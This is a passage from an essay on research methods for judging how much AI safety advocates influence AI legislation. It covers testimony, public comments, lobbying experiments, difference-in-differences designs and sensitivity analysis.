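1. well-informed people with a reason to play down the organisation's role, such as a rival organisation;
2. well-informed people with no reason to mislead, such as officials or politicians who took part in the decision;
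3. well-informed people with a reason to mislead, such as the organisation's campaign partners;
4. people who know less about what happened.

The ranking is sensible but easy to misapply to AI. A trade association that fought a bill may be a less reliable rival witness than it seems, because it may gain by exaggerating the movement's role. Opponents of AI regulation have often presented it as the work of a small, well-funded network, and Dür notes that groups sometimes inflate an opponent's influence to provoke a backlash. Another safety group competing for the same grants would be a better witness, if it knew enough.

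Politicians' accounts of who influenced them are also hard to rank by reliability. Politicians like to claim they made up their own minds, as Governor Newsom did when he credited SB 53 to experts he had convened. In private, they may instead overstate an advocate's influence because they want that advocate's goodwill.

The EAR instrument, published by Bas Arts and Piet Verschuren in 1999, combines testimony with documents in a fixed procedure. As Dür explains, E stands for "ego-perception", an actor's view of its own influence; A for "alter-perception", other key players' views of that influence; and R for the researcher's analysis through process tracing. For the Illinois audits, the researcher would ask the Secure AI Project what it had achieved, ask the sponsors, the two companies and the trade groups what they thought it had achieved, and check all the answers against the drafts.

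E and A may agree only because everyone read the same news story, and the companies may know little about what advocates told a sponsor in private. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on R, and researchers can disagree even about what counts as influence. Dür gives the example of an oil companies' forum that successfully opposed a European fund to compensate for oil pollution. The case study still concluded that the forum had little influence, because it had affected only technical questions. Similarly, one researcher could dismiss a one-year delay to audits as a technical change, while another could count it as influence because it spares companies a year of audits.

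### When even the campaigners don't know

The head of 1Day Sooner, an advocacy non-profit, has given an unusually frank account of how little a campaigner may know about the decision they are trying to influence. The group wanted the World Health Organization to approve the R21 malaria vaccine for purchase by aid agencies (a step called prequalification), and believed that friction and perhaps political pressure were slowing the process. It publicly called for a timeline, asked the philosopher Peter Singer to mention the issue in an article, and encouraged journalists to ask questions. It expected to wait until January at the earliest, and probably longer. A few days before Christmas 2023, a journalist sent the group a press release announcing the approval.

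When asked whether the campaign had sped up the approval, the head of 1Day Sooner said they didn't know. Journalists' questions could plausibly have alarmed the approving organisation's press office into hurrying the process, but nobody at 1Day Sooner had seen this happen. The early date is weak evidence either way. Even the campaigners hadn't expected success so quickly, so the date was surprising whether or not the campaign had worked, and the approval may have been further along than outsiders realised.

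The same person was more confident about an earlier campaign to reimburse living kidney donors for their costs, because they had seen some of the Trump administration's text in advance and followed its reasoning. SB 53's sponsors had similar access, but most AI safety groups lack it in Washington. Even an insider, though, may not know whether officials would have acted without the campaign.

In a reply to this account, someone who works in communications suggested asking decision-makers why they acted. This person had asked people in Washington about the rise of political interest in AI safety, and they "overwhelmingly" named the statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

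This is very weak evidence. It is one person's summary of an unknown number of informal conversations, and those who answered may have named the statement because it was the most memorable event of that spring. The Senate had held the first of its hearings on AI oversight two weeks earlier, so political interest was already rising, and ChatGPT had been available for six months. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the statement. Even if it changed minds in Washington, it may have done so because they signed it, and an account of the movement's influence needs to establish whether that was the reason. An interviewer could get better evidence by asking each official what they had been planning before the statement and whose signature they noticed.

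### Comments to agencies and hearings in the Senate

Public comments and hearings leave much better records than private conversations, and two studies from 2026 examine those records for AI.

Tran and colleagues, writing in November, collected comments on 40 AI-related requests and proposed rules from ten federal agencies, choosing only those to which the government later responded. They started with 13,698 comments and kept 2,664 after removing form letters, supplementary files and comments shorter than two pages. They sorted the commenters into individuals, civil society organisations, trade associations and coalitions, businesses, universities and government bodies. They then used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited. In a sample they checked, about four in five extractions were correct.

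Comments from civil society organisations contained 2.3 times as many citations as business comments of equal length, and comments from universities contained 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Commenters of all types commonly cited their own work, but 38 of the 779 commenters in that part of the study made 55% of these self-citations. Those 38 included civil society groups, businesses, universities and trade associations. Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of companies using comments alone to swamp regulators with technical information.

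The paper measured what commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. Many of the requests had not led to any regulation, so the comments could not be compared with an outcome. Even a reply from an agency would be poor evidence of influence, because agencies often mention comments they have rejected, perhaps to protect themselves in court. The paper cites Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

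The study separates companies from civil society, but it doesn't separate the AI safety movement from other groups. A group worried about extinction and a group worried about copyright would both count as civil society, while a movement-funded centre at a university would count as a university. Discarding the form letters also removes evidence of advocacy, since a shared template can reveal who organised a campaign. Researchers could fix much of this by relabelling the organisations and tracing a few specific requests into the final documents.

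Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied about 15 hours of testimony from the six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She grouped statements by theme and found that industry witnesses promoted, and senators repeated, the ideas that AI has tremendous potential benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it in an American way. She argues that these ideas made strong regulation look impractical or unpatriotic. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, mentioned the experts who wanted a pause in AI development but said he didn't think it would happen. So advocates had made him aware of the proposal without persuading him that it was feasible.

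Some of the apparent influence doesn't fit the order of events. Leach quotes William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia saying that the AI "genie is already out of the bottle", and then Senator Cory Booker using the same metaphor. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have picked it up from that testimony, and the phrase is so common that each could have used it independently. The timing fits her example of medical benefits better, since Sam Altman spoke of curing cancer at the first hearing and Blumenthal did so at the second. That is still weak evidence, because people were making the same promise everywhere.

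Leach also has no separate category for safety advocates, so her study can't distinguish their influence from that of companies. She puts Dario Amodei under the technology industry and Stuart Russell, who had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, under academia. She uses Russell's estimate of AI's enormous economic value as an example of how widely people outside the industry shared its optimism. She counts Yoshua Bengio, who signed the same letter, and Helen Toner of CSET, a former OpenAI board member, as both academia and industry.

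## Experiments and natural experiments

Archives and interviews can't show how legislators would have voted if nobody had lobbied them. An experiment comes closer, because researchers choose at random which legislators are lobbied.

Suppose a safety group briefs half the members of a legislature, chosen at random. On average, members of the two halves will be equally likely to have been visited by Anthropic, to represent districts that want regulation, or to have read alarming news about Mythos. A later difference in votes must then come from the briefing or from chance, and statistical tests show how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. In the omitted-variable formula, $\delta$, the association between advocacy and its allies, is zero on average. The allies are still active, so the experiment measures what a briefing adds to their efforts, which may be more or less than it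 would achieve alone.

### What experiments on legislators have found

The experiments on legislators' votes come from other policy fields. In an early one, which Daniel Bergan published in 2009, supporters of an upcoming New Hampshire bill e-mailed randomly selected state legislators, who each received about three messages. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post that reviews such campaigns, reports that the e-mails made recipients 20 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill.

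*Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan, 2015) describes a second experiment, which Bergan ran with Rick Cole during a 2011 campaign for an anti-bullying bill in Michigan. A consulting firm phoned voters, described the bill and connected willing voters to their legislator. The researchers aimed for 22, 33 or 65 calls to each targeted legislator and none to the rest. The targeted legislators were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill, and extra calls made no difference. Bergan expects smaller effects on issues that are well publicised or divide the parties. Unlike SB 1047, Michigan's 2025 bill on catastrophic AI risk was not well publicised.

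In both states an organised campaign worked through members of the public, so the results don't separate the campaign's influence from the public's. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) describes a 2020 experiment by Yan that did separate them. A phone call from an interest group's employee made state legislators no more likely to support the group's bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents made them more likely to.

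*Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (Butler and Nickerson, 2011) tested whether telling legislators what voters think can change their votes without anyone making a request. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the governor's spending proposals for a special session in 2008, then sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the rest to vote in line with local opinion. AI safety advocates could therefore influence votes just by reporting public opinion, provided that legislators trust the poll and don't already know what their voters think. The rival polls on SB 1047 would have made it difficult for legislators to trust the results.

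A common problem in studies of money and access is that donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem with the help of CREDO Action, a liberal group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. In the summer of 2013, CREDO asked 191 House offices to meet with local CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns. The representatives all belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill to ban the chemical. CREDO told 64 randomly chosen offices that the members were donors and told the other 127 that they were constituents.

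The representative or the chief of staff joined the meeting in eight of the offices that heard about donors (12.5%) and three of the others (2.4%). These counts are small, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changed policy, because only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, in equal proportions from the two groups, and Congress never voted on it.

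Camp and colleagues ran four experiments between 2016 and 2018 in which three lobbyists gave information about pending bills to randomly chosen legislators in two states. The information had no detectable effect on the legislators' public positions. Three of the experiments used e-mails and counted supportive tweets, which were so rare (at most 3.4% in any group) that a small effect would have been hard to detect.

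The remaining experiment is more informative. A disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues briefed some legislators in person, and a member of the legislature's staff gave others the same information. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills on which the campaigner had briefed them, 26.7% of those covered by the staffer and 16.3% of the rest. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust staff more than advocates. But the random draw gave the staffer two especially popular bills. After adjusting for this, they estimate that the staffer raised cosponsorship by 4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.1, so the difference could easily be chance. However, the same staffer had raised cosponsorship by about 5 points in an experiment the year before.

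The setting of a lobbying meeting may also matter. In *Social Lobbying*, a lobbying firm randomly assigned legislators to a meeting outside the office, a meeting in the office or no contact. Legislators whom the firm met outside the office were the most likely to publicly support its client's policy.

The lobbyists in Camp and colleagues' study approached legislators after the text of the bills was largely settled. SB 53's sponsors helped to write the bill, and none of these experiments randomised that kind of involvement.

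Rasmussen and Otjes ran an experiment in Denmark and the Netherlands that directly compared the influence of public opinion and interest groups on elected officials. According to *Lobbying and Legislative Representation* (Serlin and You, 2025), public opinion strongly affected how the officials intended to vote, while interest groups only reinforced the views of those already inclined to agree. Intentions are easier to change than votes, so the result is suggestive at best.

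### An experiment on AI policy

In late 2021 Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to e-mail more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy and invite them to a webinar. As they report in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, they randomly varied whether the e-mail contained a story, expert information or just the think tank's background, and whether it stressed ethics or technological competition. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition.

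Compared with the background e-mails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. Engagement meant clicking a link, registering for the webinar or attending it. The ethical and competitive messages did equally well. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) adds that legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to respond.

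This shows that an outside group could get legislators' attention on AI, at least when fewer groups were competing for it, a year before ChatGPT. It doesn't show that the e-mails changed anyone's position. One think tank sent all the e-mails, so the experiment also can't compare an advocate with a company.

No published experiment or natural experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how lobbying affects AI laws or the legislators who work on them. Researchers such as Lundgren and Tallberg have recently randomised what citizens read about AI rules, but these experiments measure citizens' preferences, which influence laws only indirectly.

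### Briefings from a safety group, a company, both or neither

An experiment designed to separate the AI safety movement from a company would assign each legislator at random to one of four groups, or arms. One arm would get a briefing on a bill from a safety group, another a briefing from a supportive company, another both, and the last neither. Suppose that these shares of legislators then support the bill:

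| Support for the bill (invented) | No company briefing | Company briefing |
|---|---|---|
| No safety briefing | 40% | 46% |
| Safety briefing | 50% | 62% |

The safety group's briefing adds 10 points alone and 16 when the company also gives one. The difference between those effects is the interaction. If $m_{SC}$ is support in each arm, with $S$ and $C$ equal to 1 when legislators receive the safety group's and the company's briefing, the interaction is

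$$m_{11}-m_{10}-m_{01}+m_{00} = 62-50-46+40 = 6 \text{ points}.$$

A positive interaction means that the allies strengthen each other, and a negative one means that they partly duplicate each other. Researchers can rarely tell which is true from records of real bills, because these seldom include cases in which only one of the two lobbied.

The experiment would miss any influence that advocates have by persuading the company, because the researchers decide whom the company briefs. Legislators in the "both" arm also get two briefings instead of one. A fifth arm that heard from the safety group twice would show whether any added effect comes from the company or just from repetition.

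Lobbyists would be hard to recruit, because a company or safety group would have to refrain from lobbying half the legislature on a bill it cared about. Camp and colleagues had to exclude some party leaders because their lobbyist insisted on contacting them. An AI experiment would probably have to exclude the sponsor and the committee chairs for the same reason, though they have the most power over a bill's text. Randomisation also can't be used to measure the effect of lobbying a state's governor, because each state has only one.

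Legislators also talk to each other. If 40% of unbriefed legislators would normally support the bill, but news of the briefing raises this to 43%, a true effect of 10 points will look like 7. With four arms, this leakage makes every group a little more like the one that received both briefings, so it usually shrinks the interaction too. An opponent who finds out which offices the safety group has visited may visit them as well, and the experiment would then measure the combined effect of the briefing and the opponent's response.

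The New Mexico experiment shows how hard leakage is to measure. Alexander Coppock reanalysed it in 2014 and concluded that legislators had passed the survey results on to colleagues, nearly doubling the total effect. *Information Spillovers* (Coppock 2017) withdrew this conclusion because a coding error had made all legislators look equally close in ideology. The corrected analysis could not rule out that hearing the results second-hand lowered support for the bill by as much as 32.5 points or raised it by as much as 20.

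Researchers can reduce leakage by assigning whole groups of offices that work closely together to the same arm. But legislators in the same group tend to vote alike, so each adds less information. With $g$ legislators in a group and a correlation of $r$ between their votes, the experiment needs $1+(g-1)r$ times as many legislators as it would if each were assigned separately. For groups of ten and a correlation of 0.05, that is 45% more.

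### Why one legislature is too small

Suppose that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise in support from 40% to 50%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of legislators they need in each arm is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.4\times0.6+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.5-0.4)^2} \approx 384.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. A more exact formula gives about 390 per arm, or 1,560 for all four. California has 120 state legislators, Illinois 177 and New York 213. Only New Hampshire, with 424 legislators, could fill even one arm.

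The design can use its sample more efficiently by comparing all legislators who received the safety briefing with all who did not, whatever they heard from the company. In California, each group would have 60 legislators. Even then, the effect would have to be about 25 percentage points for the researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is larger than any effect found in the experiments on votes.

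Small experiments also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 60 legislators in each group, a difference has to reach about 18 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 10 points, every significant estimate in the right direction will be far too high. This may partly explain why the New Hampshire estimate was larger than the one from Michigan.

The interaction is the most interesting result and the hardest to detect, because its estimate combines the chance errors of four arms instead of two. Detecting an interaction of 10 points takes about 770 legislators per arm, or 3,080 in total. Detecting one of 5 points takes four times as many, about 12,300, but the country has fewer than 7,500 state legislators.

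Researchers can get more precise estimates from a small sample in two ways. One is to adjust for party and past votes. If these explain half the variation in support, the experiment needs about half as many legislators. The other is to randomise which bills each legislator is briefed on. Adam Zelizer met about 75 legislators and briefed each on four bills chosen at random from 16, he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. The same design gave Camp and colleagues 1,296 legislator-bill pairs from 81 legislators.

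No legislature has 16 bills on catastrophic AI risk, but one bill may have several provisions, such as audits, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. A safety group could brief each legislator on a random few of these, and researchers could then ask for the legislator's views on all of them. But a briefing on audits might also change what a legislator thinks of incident reporting, which would again be leakage, this time between provisions.

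### Comparing states over time

When researchers can't assign advocacy at random, they look for events that exposed some places to it and not others. A difference-in-differences study compares how outcomes changed in the two groups over the same period.

Researchers already use the method to study AI laws. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) tests whether candidates used less AI-generated material once their state had a law in force. It compares them with earlier candidates in the same state and with candidates in other states in the same year. This estimates the effect of the laws, whereas a study of advocacy would need to measure whether a law passed, or how much support it had, as the outcome.

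Suppose that advocates open an office in state A and not in state B. Support among legislators rises from 30% to 55% in A and from 30% to 45% in B. The estimated effect is

$$(55-30)-(45-30) = 10 \text{ points}.$$

This removes the effects of lasting differences between the states and of any national event that affects both equally. It relies on the parallel trends assumption, which here means that without the office, support in A would have risen by the same 15 points as in B.

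This assumption could easily fail in AI policy, because advocates choose promising states. If support in A would have risen by 20 points anyway, the office added only 5. Serlin and You found this kind of selection in Congress, where legislators from more conservative districts hear more from conservative groups. Opponents choose their states too. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York spending on bills like the RAISE Act, which would make the comparison understate what advocates achieved there.

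States also copy one another. If 5 of the 15 points in B came from legislators who had read A's bill, B received part of the treatment and the true effect in A was 15 points. Some ideas reach every state at once, such as the model policies in the *State AI Policy Toolkit* from ALEC, a conservative network of state legislators. Choosing promising states makes the estimate too high and copying makes it too low, but there is no reason to expect the errors to cancel out.

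National events don't always affect states equally. Fortune reported in June 2026 that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after Donald Trump warned them not to. A Republican legislature may have taken the warning more seriously than a Democratic one. In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, the political scientist Srinivas Parinandi says that party and institutional capacity shape which AI policies states pursue. Researchers should therefore at least match states on both.

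The standard check is whether the states were moving in parallel before the advocates arrived. Laws on catastrophic AI risk have very little earlier history to examine, since California's first such bill dates from 2024.

### When a company changes its position

An event study tracks an outcome at short intervals before and after an event and looks for a sudden change. It assumes that nothing else relevant happened at the time, that nobody adjusted in advance and that the outcome didn't cause the event.

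The effect of Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is hard to isolate. The endorsement came three days after the last amendments, which could have won votes by themselves. Wiener's office had been working with Anthropic and may have known the endorsement was coming. A company also has more reason to endorse a bill that looks likely to pass. OpenAI's move from lobbying against SB 53 to backing Illinois SB 315 has similar problems, since Mythos was changing the debate at about the same time.

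Legislators' support for a bill is also hard to track through votes, because they vote on it only a few times. Weekly counts of cosponsors or public statements would be better, but even a clear jump in those counts would show only the company's influence, not the movement's.

Studies of timing can also mistake whoever reacts first for the cause. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff found that the public's attention to AI shifted before federal policymakers' attention did, but only when the public was discussing economic effects. The public may have influenced policymakers, or the same news may have reached the public first.

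### Accidents that change who has influence

Lobbyists sometimes lose a connection for reasons outside their control. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012) studied lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. De Figueiredo and Richter report that these lobbyists' revenue fell by 23% after the senator retired or lost an election. The lobbyists' expertise had not changed, so the fall suggests that clients had been paying partly for the connection. This assumes that the senator's departure affected the lobbyists' income only by ending that connection. The study measured what clients would pay for, which may not be what changes policy.

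The same approach could work for AI, which has many lobbyists to study. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 who reported working on the subject in 2025. The 2026 midterms removed several senators, which will cut some of these lobbyists' connections. But AI super PACs spent money on the elections, so AI politics may have influenced some of the departures. The movement's side of the comparison would also be small. In 2004, according to figures cited by de Figueiredo and Richter, groups organised around an issue or ideology accounted for 2% of federal lobbying spending, against more than 84% for companies and trade associations.

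California will provide a test in January 2027, when Wiener leaves the state senate for Congress and SB 53's sponsors lose their closest ally in Sacramento. If their next bills do worse, their connection to him may have mattered. But Newsom leaves office the same month, so the change of governor could also explain the result.

Other chance events affect how closely voters follow politics. *Special Interest Groups Versus Voters and the Political Economics of Attention* (2024) examined 666 votes in the US House of Representatives from 2005 to 2018. Representatives were more likely to vote against their constituents' wishes if they had received more money from groups that opposed those wishes, and this pattern was stronger when events such as natural disasters distracted the media. The design assumes that a disaster affects such votes only by drawing attention away from politics. It could help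 measure the influence of AI companies that oppose popular rules, but it would be less useful for studying the safety movement, which usually agrees with voters.

### How strong a hidden ally would have to be

Since researchers can't prove that their assumptions hold, they should report how wrong the assumptions would have to be to overturn the result. Suppose a study of AI bills finds that advocacy raises the chance of passage by 12 points, with a standard error of 4. By the omitted-variable formula, leaving out an ally's influence biases the estimate by that influence's effect on passage multiplied by its association with advocacy. A bias of 12 points would account for the whole estimate, and a bias of just over 4 points would be enough to make it statistically insignificant.

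| How much more often the ally supports bills with advocacy | Ally's effect needed to erase the result | Ally's effect needed to make it insignificant |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 60 points | 21 points |
| 40 points | 30 points | 10 points |
| 80 points | 15 points | 5 points |

An ally could account for the advocates' apparent influence with only a modest effect of its own if it nearly always supports the same bills, but it would need an implausibly large effect if it chooses its bills almost independently of them. Several allies in AI policy may support nearly all the same bills as the advocates.

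Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value reduces the table to one number. Let $f$ be the estimate divided by its standard error and by the square root of the degrees of freedom (roughly the number of bills minus the number of factors in the analysis). With 100 degrees of freedom, $f$ is $3/\sqrt{100}=0.3$, and

$$RV = \tfrac12\left(\sqrt{f^4+4f^2}-f^2\right) \approx 0.26.$$

An ally's unmeasured influence would reduce the estimated effect to zero if it explained 26% of the variation in both advocacy and passage that the measured factors leave unexplained. If it explained less than 26% of each, some of the effect would remain.

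Researchers can judge whether 26% is a lot by looking at the allies they can measure. Suppose that a large company's public endorsement adds 15 points to a bill's chances and is 40 points more common when advocates are campaigning. Leaving the endorsement out of the analysis would create a bias of 6 points, so a hidden ally would have to create twice as much bias to erase the 12-point result. A second company probably wouldn't create that much, but a governor who had privately decided to sign a safety bill might, because that decision could greatly raise the bill's chances and sponsors would time their campaigns around it.

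If advocates had persuaded the governor to sign, however, the governor would be a mediator and not a source of bias.
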